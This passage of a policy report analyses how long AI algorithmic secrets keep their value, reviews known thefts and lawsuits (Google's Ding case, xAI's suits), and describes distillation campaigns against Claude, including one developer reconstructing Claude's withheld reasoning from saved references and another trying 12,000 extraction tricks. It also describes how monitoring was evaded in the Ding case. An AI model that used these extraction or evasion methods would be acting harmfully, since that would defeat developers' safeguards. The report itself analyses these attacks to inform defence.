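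The curve reflects spending as well as ideas, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's secrets became seven times as valuable. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, on much more hardware. If so, some of those methods sat unused for many months, and a thief could have used them before OpenAI did.

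The curve also has measurement problems. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. The token change came too early to create a break in 2026 on its own, but it could have distorted the slow period before the break.

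A larger problem is that loss does not capture gains from methods applied after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. A spy who judged OpenAI's research in 2024 by its loss curve would have seen almost no progress and missed a major new method.

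### What a lead is worth

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a lead of t years is worth r^t times the computing power. If r is 3, a six-month lead is worth 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times the computing power, and a one-year lead is worth 3 times. The table shows the same calculation for the two ends of the interval from Ho and colleagues, and for progress twice as fast as the usual estimate.

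| Yearly improvement | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Lead needed for 10× | Lead needed for 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6.3-fold | 1.6× | 2.5× | 6.3× | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 9-fold | 1.7× | 3× | 9× | 1 year | 2.1 years |

The last row is there because progress may have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Capability is not the same as efficiency, but if the pace of improvement in methods alone had doubled, efficiency gains would have risen from threefold to ninefold a year, and each month of lead would be worth more.

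By these multiples, a rival with a third of the leader's computing power and methods a year behind would be at a ninefold disadvantage. Stealing all the leader's methods would reduce this to threefold, the same improvement as tripling the rival's supply of chips. If the rival were only six months behind, the theft would be like multiplying its computing power by 1.7, which is useful but much less than the threefold increase it needs to match the leader's computing power.

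Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a much bigger claim. He predicts that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. By comparison, he guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold. He assumes algorithmic progress of close to threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about two years and a hundredfold advantage about four. He did expect American companies to be years ahead, provided they kept their secrets.

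He had a second reason, which the table does not capture. Some new methods achieve things that older methods could not achieve with any amount of computing power, so their value cannot be expressed as a multiple of it. He expected developers to run out of useful training text, after which a rival without the next big idea would be stuck, however many chips it had. But such methods are rare, and his claim depends on companies keeping their lead for years.

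Chips can also be less of a barrier than the size of the largest data centers suggests. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, 30,000 chips could do 10²⁶ calculations in a little over three months. Many companies and governments could assemble that many chips, but they would still need computing power for experiments, where stolen methods would save them the most.

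### How long the reasoning secret lasted

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, are the best-documented case of a valuable method spreading. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The training rewards whatever steps led to a correct result, and the model gradually learns to plan, check its work and try again.

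OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates the full release to December and estimates that o1 could do programming tasks that take a person 40 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4. In January 2025, four months after the preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and published a paper describing how it had trained the model.

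The secret actually lasted longer, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before showing the product. Having the method did not make R1 an equal product. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and open models became good enough for serious coding only in mid-2026.

Large-scale reasoning training may have spread slowly even among the leading companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got the same boost from the method, but Anthropic got it a year later, long after DeepSeek's paper. Anthropic would have spent that year acquiring the practical skill and building the systems to do this training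 at scale.

The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents helping with its research. Anthropic was also gaining from later training stages before late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on Kaplan's index, compared with 133 for its predecessor, although their pre-training losses were almost the same. The industry-wide acceleration also depends somewhat on the test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. It found none on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

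So at least two parts of the reasoning secret had different lifespans. The central idea stayed secret for a few months after the product appeared, and the knowledge of how to get the most out of it may have stayed secret for a year or more.

### How far open models trail

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones also indicates how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a comparison by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which used METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares cybersecurity skills. The last column of the table shows what each lag would be worth at a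 threefold gain per year if it were due entirely to methods.

| Measure | Source | Lag | Worth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days | 1.3× |
| Model scores, Amazon Ergo | Raschka | 177 days | 1.7× |
| Length of task | Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | 4.4 months | 1.5× |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months | 1.7–1.9× |

Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of a few months to a year, so the gap has probably narrowed.

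These figures may be too low for several reasons. Companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the public frontier is behind the real one. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. The best open models also need a lot of hardware. On Mozilla's chart, the best one that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below. Cloutier and colleagues add that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests will mismeasure the gap over time. Moonshot says Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

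The lag may overstate the lead that comes from secrets, though, because part of it is due to chips. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in training runs doubled every six months, or fourfold a year. If that still held and methods improved threefold a year, the frontier would advance 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, and a lag of 4.4 months would correspond to a disadvantage of about 2.5-fold. A rival with a third of the leader's computing power would be that far behind even if its methods were slightly better.

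Price data offer some support for this. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, open models offered the best performance for the money at low and middling prices, while closed models had the highest peak performance. That is roughly what one would expect if the followers had good methods but fewer chips, although closed models' higher profit margins would produce a similar pattern.

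### Why a short lag does not prove theft

A lag of three or four months could result from espionage, but it could also arise without any theft, so the lag alone doesn't show that someone is stealing.

Algorithmic discoveries spread most simply through publication. Every competitor learned of the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws this way, and of reasoning training once DeepSeek described it. A company that keeps a method secret cannot stop someone else from making and publishing the same discovery.

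Rivals also rediscover methods, and they can tell from a successful product where to look. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much progress people can make without any secrets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in roughly two years. That is about 5.7-fold a year, faster than the historical average, but the model is so small that some of the tricks may not work on frontier models.

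METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup took contributors about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. A 33-fold gain is about 350 such steps, so the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours of labor, at a cost of $900,000. The estimate is very uncertain and leaves out the cost of chips, but it suggests that a well-funded rival can pay to rediscover a lot on its own. Contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a leaked list of those failures would save a rival that time.

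AI may make rediscovery even easier. In METR's test, models starting from an already highly optimized version of the speedrun found further gains of 1 to 1.5 percent. OpenAI expects much larger gains and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. It points to deep learning's long history of simple insights that people missed for years. If AI systems are good at finding such insights, any rival with a capable model could rediscover a secret that might otherwise have lasted five years. The leader would also make new discoveries faster, so its advantage could stay just as large even if each secret lasted a shorter time.

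Distillation and hiring also shorten the lag. A company that distills a rival's model can seem closer to the leader's research than it is, and outsiders can't tell whether a company rediscovered a method or learned it from a new engineer.

Microsoft's MAI-2 shows how hard it is to separate these routes. Its base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi reports. The two losses are unusually comparable because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. But because Microsoft has that kind of access to OpenAI, its result is poor evidence of what an independent rival could rediscover.

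The same is true of DeepSeek. R1 came out four months after o1's preview, which had already shown that the approach worked. An independent team could have met that schedule, particularly if it had started earlier, and so could a team that had stolen notes or trained on another model's answers. The release date alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Evidence for theft would have to be more specific, such as copied code, an arbitrary setting that two teams would be unlikely to choose independently, or records of someone moving files.

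A short lag is also weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim. He could reply that followers are only months behind because the secrets leaked, and that better security would have produced a lead of years. The history of publication and rediscovery makes that unlikely for most methods, but nobody can test how the past two years would have gone with better security.

### What this means for protection

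Suppose rivals discover most secrets on their own after about six months, but take three years to find a few. A defense that delays a thief by three months would then prevent half of the harm from losing a six-month secret, but only a twelfth of the harm from losing a three-year one. Delay is nearly as good as prevention for short-lived secrets, so inexpensive measures such as need-to-know sharing and careful conference talks are worth having even if a determined spy could get around them. A sealed building makes little sense for a secret that rivals will discover before the building is finished.

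Delay could also limit the secrets a company loses when competitors hire its staff. Situational Awareness gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge for long periods even though their staff could reveal enough in an hour to destroy it. Many of these firms pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months. If secrets typically last six months, a year's wait would outlast most of them, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

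Because algorithmic secrets lose their value quickly, an ongoing leak can do more damage than a single theft. A rival that steals all of the leader's methods once will catch up, but if methods improve threefold a year, it will be behind by a factor of 1.7 after six months unless it makes progress of its own. A spy who stays in place for two years keeps the rival level with the leader throughout. Finding existing leaks therefore deserves as much attention as preventing new ones, and a company that discovers an old breach should not assume the damage is over.

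The few long-lived secrets justify the strict levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their framework for choosing security one insight at a time, so a company can reserve those levels for the secrets that need them. But it is hard to know which insights those are. The transformer improved small models only slightly and large models enormously, so a company that tests a new idea only on small models may underrate it. By the time the company learns the idea's value from a large run, the idea may already be in a chat channel that hundreds of people can read.

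A company could restrict every promising method at first, then relax the rules for a method once a rival publishes it or larger tests show that its benefit is minor. It would keep the tightest limits on methods whose benefit grows with scale. Those methods probably also take rivals the longest to rediscover, because a rival without a large cluster cannot run the experiments that would reveal them.

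## What known thefts, breaches and lawsuits show

Network logs and court evidence can sometimes show whether one company stole from another, but a short lag between the two companies cannot. Few cases are public, and the best documented are thefts by employees who copied documents or code. The largest are campaigns in which Chinese companies trained their models on answers from an American company's model.

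### A Google engineer and 500 files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and wrote software that helps graphics processors run AI work efficiently in the company's data centers. His job gave him permission to read much of what he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023.

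Google monitored and logged certain data transfers. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because a new PDF doesn't carry the original file's name or labels.

The files included specifications for two versions of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, and for its graphics-processor systems. They also covered the software that divides work among thousands of chips. At the trial, prosecutors put the total at more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The prosecutors listed no model weights, and the documents mostly explained how to build an AI supercomputer, not how to train a model on one. At 3,000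 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text is about 6 megabytes, or three millionths the size of a one-trillion-parameter weights file.

While Ding was copying the files, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he joined Rongshu's investor meetings. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing AI training clusters. A document he circulated that November cited experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

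Ding also had an intern scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China, prosecutors said in court papers quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google had software that raised an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. The indictment mentions no such alert in Ding's case, so he may have stayed off the network while abroad or disguised his location.

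Google first noticed a problem on or soon after December 2, 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Around December 29, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Investigators searched his past network activity only after that, and found the 500 earlier uploads more than 19 months after the first one.

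The logs used to convict Ding were already there during the theft, but they did not stop it. They were good evidence once someone had a reason to read them. The first discovery led to an interview and a signed promise instead of a full search. Ding also made himself unusually easy to find. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology. A quieter thief who used the same method might still be undetected.

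In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to about 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution for what the judge called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property."

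The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

The case gives little idea of what such a theft is worth. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). His lawyers later said that Zhisuan was defunct. If both claims are true, the best-documented theft of AI secrets may have given no competitor any advantage.

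### Outside intrusions, and the missing weights

In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff but did not inform the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, more than a year after the staff learned of it.

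Of these cases, the OpenAI forum breach comes closest to a confirmed theft of conversation. Employees had typed their discussions there, so an intruder could copy them. OpenAI has not published what they wrote, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the material was. A few sentences about a method that worked could have been worth more than all of Ding's chip specifications, or the intruder may have found mostly small talk about projects that later failed.

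In April 2026, contractors for an outside vendor gained access to Anthropic models, but not to the weights. Someone who can only query a model loses access as soon as the company closes the account, and the company can log every query until then. A thief with the weights keeps the model permanently. But query access is enough for distillation, so a long lapse of this kind could still be damaging.

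Almost no thefts of a leading company's closed weights are publicly known. The nearest cases are leaks of models that the developer had already shared. In March 2023, someone posted LLaMA's weights online after Meta had begun giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer. He added that the leaked copy was watermarked. Both leaks came from outside the developer's own network, so they are evidence of the danger of extra copies but offer little evidence about how well a guarded data center resists theft.

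The lack of known thefts could mean that weights are hard to steal, that few attackers have tried, or that the successful ones were never caught. A spy agency that stole a model would have no reason to announce it. Companies could disclose how many attempts they have detected, but they have little incentive to. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to AI companies in autumn 2026, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a reply, and no company seems to have published one.

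### xAI's engineers and the job interview

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nearly all of them went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News. xAI accused two of them of taking its secrets. It alleged that Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on post-training for its Grok 4 model, uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account. It also alleged that Jimmy Fraiture copied code and other files to his own device, reportedly including a recording of a meeting at which Musk spoke.

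xAI sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) recounts. The suit against OpenAI rested at first on circumstantial evidence. The departures came close together, the two engineers dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted messaging app Signal, and they downloaded xAI material while negotiating their job offers. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI and nothing that OpenAI itself had done.

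xAI tried again with a theory about what Li had told his interviewers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* sets out the allegations. OpenAI commonly asks candidates to present a past project, and Li, who still worked at xAI, prepared slides about Grok 4. The first slide bore the words "confidential material." Later ones covered xAI's training recipes, the methods that had given the best results and the problems the company had run into. OpenAI engineers who specialized in the same kind of training attended the talk.

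If Li described those recipes, this was a larger version of the leak at the imaginary FrontierOrg dinner, but outsiders cannot tell what he disclosed. xAI alleged only that he had conveyed the slides' contents, either by showing them or by talking. When lawyers in a separate case asked Li whether he had shared any xAI secrets with OpenAI, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

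On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the suit for good. She held that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. She also could not infer that the interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets. Li might have used the slides only as notes and never read the label aloud, or the interviewers might have thought "confidential" referred to his agreement to keep the recruitment private. The material might also have been sensitive without being valuable enough to count as a trade secret.

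Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI's engineers had known. Federal law forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, disclosing it or using it. She read "acquiring" to require some active step, so merely hearing a secret does not count. Using it afterward could still be illegal, but xAI had no evidence that OpenAI did so.

The ruling decided only whether xAI had alleged enough to continue, not whether Li took the code or gave away secrets in the interview. The separate suit against him and an FBI investigation were still under way in June, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

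xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against his prospective employer. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a Boston law firm, xAI obtained an emergency order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. That was probably the best way to contain the damage, but since Li never started work, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had put his knowledge to use.

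### What the law covers

US law protects a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information has economic value because others do not generally know it. A developer that lets every employee read its best methods may find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable measures, so compartments and access lists help in court as well as against thieves. A method also loses protection once someone publishes it. Rivals may lawfully discover a secret through their own research or by studying a product they obtained honestly.

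Ding was tried for both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, which require proof of different states of mind. For theft, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer. For economic espionage, which carries a maximum of 15 years per count instead of ten, they must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government. Prosecutors showed that Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai in late 2023 and had written that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show an intention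 to benefit the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding took the files charged in the case.

Prosecutors will face this problem repeatedly. An employee who wants to start a company abroad may harm American security as much as a recruited spy does, yet have no provable link to a foreign state, and a professional intelligence service will try to leave no evidence of its involvement.

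The executive branch can impose sanctions without a jury verdict. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms under an early-2023 law against trade-secret theft. The main target was MiraclePlus, a start-up investor. According to the indictment, a company affiliated with MiraclePlus had agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Sanctions may deter investors from backing people like Ding, but these came more than two and a half years after he left Google.

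The law gives companies much less help against ordinary job moves. California generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements. It also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets courts in some other states restrain former employees on the ground that their new jobs would inevitably lead them to use the old employer's secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a 2002 case that Beck Reed Riden describes, a court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competition. The federal statute also bars judges from stopping people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

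Courts also distinguish a company's secrets from an employee's general skill and experience, which belong to the employee. A researcher who can tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail may use that ability anywhere. The exact settings her old team found to prevent the failure are probably a trade secret, even if she memorized them and never copied a file. Most of what a senior researcher knows, such as a sense of which approaches deserve a large experiment, falls between these examples.

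Knowing what failed can also count as a trade secret, because finding out costs money. That protection is hard to apply to an engineer who changes jobs. She cannot sincerely retry a method she knows does not work, and nobody at her new company would notice that she never proposed it.

A company that sues over a trade secret has to describe the secret precisely enough for the other side to respond. This is possible for source code, a data recipe or a table of settings, but barely possible for tacit knowledge. The law is therefore weakest at protecting know-how that a rival can gain only by hiring someone.

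Even a company that knows what was taken may be unable to prove that a rival used it. In older cases, the rival's product often contained the evidence. Beck Reed Riden cite one in which the software company Autodesk alleged that a competitor's product had the same odd bugs as its own. In another, *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a self-driving company sued a former chief executive whose new firm had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The new firm had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code would need it.

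An AI company could use both kinds of evidence, but they would be harder to find. A stolen training method affects billions of weights slightly and may leave no recognizable feature in any of them. The whole industry is also progressing so fast that a rival's sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft, and a large developer can usually show that it was already working on something similar. The most convincing records are the rival's own notes, code history and messages, but a plaintiff can normally demand these only after a judge has let the case proceed, a stage xAI never reached.

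### Copying by asking questions

The largest known campaigns to take abilities from a frontier developer did not involve access to its weights or internal files. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models, according to Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, in SecurityWeek.

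Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives the most detailed figures. The company attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese developers and published the number of exchanges (one request and its reply) for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
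| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume both were active for all three months. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied more on middlemen. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect such records itself.

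Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers mostly used proxy services. These open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but the developer gave them Claude's answer and saved it for training. Some of these requests contained passwords, company plans and police data.

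Claude's written reasoning was the most valuable thing to collect, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the result alone. Anthropic normally withholds the raw reasoning and sends customers a coded reference to it, so that Claude can retrieve it later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

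Distillation also gets past the technical defenses for weights. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each. A service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day would send 92 terabytes in the same three months, so the campaign would make up 0.3 percent of its traffic. Exchanges full of code and reasoning are probably longer, but even at 20 kilobytes each they would make up only about 3 percent. An egress limit loose enough for normal business would let all of it through. Checking that each answer came from the model would not help either, because the answers a distiller collects do come from the model. Confidential computing is irrelevant because a distiller never tries to read the weights.

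A developer can only try to recognize the customers who are distilling its models. Anthropic looks for signs of proxy networks, blocks requests that resemble an extraction campaign, summarizes Claude's reasoning and requires some users to prove their identity. These measures make distillation harder but do not stop it. After Anthropic banned a set of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Zhipu gave up on collecting cybersecurity answers from Fable, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's top model, which they judged less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

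The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the copiers gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Xiaomi used some to grade other answers. Anthropic found in internal experiments that distillation could bring large gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has an interest in presenting their progress as copied. Its evidence that the campaigns took place comes from its own server records and is stronger than its evidence of how much they contributed to any particular Chinese model.

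Trade-secret law doesn't fit distillation well, because a company can hardly claim that the answers it sells are secret. It has a stronger claim that the reasoning it withholds is. Using stolen payment cards or API keys is a crime for any purpose, and a distiller who signs up under a false name also breaks the terms of service. Enforcing these laws and terms against a company in another country is harder.

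### Why the record favors copied files

The cases in which information left a company differ in what they left behind.

| Case | What left | Route | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents | Personal cloud account | Network logs and the files themselves |
| OpenAI's forum | Written discussions | Intrusion into the messaging system | Signs of intrusion that OpenAI found |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Source code | Personal cloud account | The copied files |
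| Li, xAI (alleged) | Training methods | Job interview | Slides, but no known record of his words |
| Fraiture, xAI (alleged) | Code and a recording | Personal device | The copied files |
| Distillation of Claude | Answers and reasoning | Customer accounts | Server records |

Almost everything taken in these cases passed through a computer that kept a record. A prosecutor can show a jury an upload time, a file and the account that received it. If Ding had instead explained Google's chip software to his investors from memory, that would have been equally illegal, but Google's logs would not have recorded it, and it would have been discovered only if a listener came forward.

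An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 100 secrets leak in a year, ten through copied files and 90 through conversation, and investigators can prove half of the file thefts but only one in 100 of the conversations. About six cases will come to light, and five of them will involve files. If 90 secrets leak through files and ten through conversation instead, about 45 cases will come to light, nearly all involving files. Most known cases involve copied files in both scenarios, so the public record cannot show which route leaks more secrets. It neither supports nor contradicts the experts who ranked human sources as the top threat.

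The number of known cases is no better guide, because companies also choose what to reveal. OpenAI kept the forum breach private until reporters learned of it, while Anthropic published details of the distillation campaigns. A company may find it easier to accuse foreign rivals of cheating to get its product than to admit that an intruder read its employees' discussions. Governments also have reasons to publicize some cases and keep others classified.

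Li's interview is the only one of these cases in which a secret may have leaked mainly through speech. It became public because xAI also accused him of copying its source code, sued him and examined his slides. If he had taken no files and used no slides, xAI would probably never have known to investigate.

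## What companies disclose and outside reviews find

Outsiders can judge a company's current defenses only from what it publishes and from the few people it has allowed to examine them, because court cases and breaches reveal weaknesses after the fact. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal groups and insiders.

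The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah. Other outlets' summaries of the story do not reveal whether the assessors simulated attacks or only checked which measures were in place.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, was slightly more critical. She told the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3," according to Gupta's Hindustan Times article *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen thinks they need the US government's help, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

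Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter cybercriminals but perhaps not states. That may be too generous, because a company just below SL3 has not finished putting in place the measures against criminals and insiders. It might still lose its weights to a well-organized gang or a disgruntled engineer.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek outlet Protothema. Anthropic called the problem a matter of national security that companies and governments must solve together. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the computers its developers use, according to *חשש בארה"ב*,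 a report by the Israeli news site ynet.

### What Anthropic's protections cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's defenses, listing ten notable controls on the weights of its stronger models. Anthropic calls this standard of protection ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy that is different from RAND's similarly named SL3.

| Control | How it works |
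|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems |
| Two-party approval | A second employee must approve access to weights |
| Software allowlist | Employees' devices run only programs approved in advance |
| Hardware security keys | Logins require a physical key that fake login pages cannot fool |
| Device authorization | Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights |
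| Cloud storage restrictions | Cloud settings block anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Barriers between systems slow an intruder who has entered one of them |
| Central monitoring | Software collects activity records and flags unusual patterns |
| Network source rules | Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved location |

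Four of the ten measures Anthropic lists (security keys, device authorization, short sessions and source rules) make it harder to steal a login or use a stolen one. This emphasis is sensible because RAND's experts thought even amateurs had a fair chance of tricking an employee into revealing a password. The list omits confidential computing, which RAND wanted companies to start using within about a year of its 2024 study. Anthropic might still use some, since it presents the list as a selection.

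Readers also learn little from a list of controls about how strong those controls are. Stealing the 2 terabytes in the earlier example would take 23 days at an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second, but under six hours at 100 megabytes per second. Anthropic does not publish its egress limit or the number of people who can access the weights.

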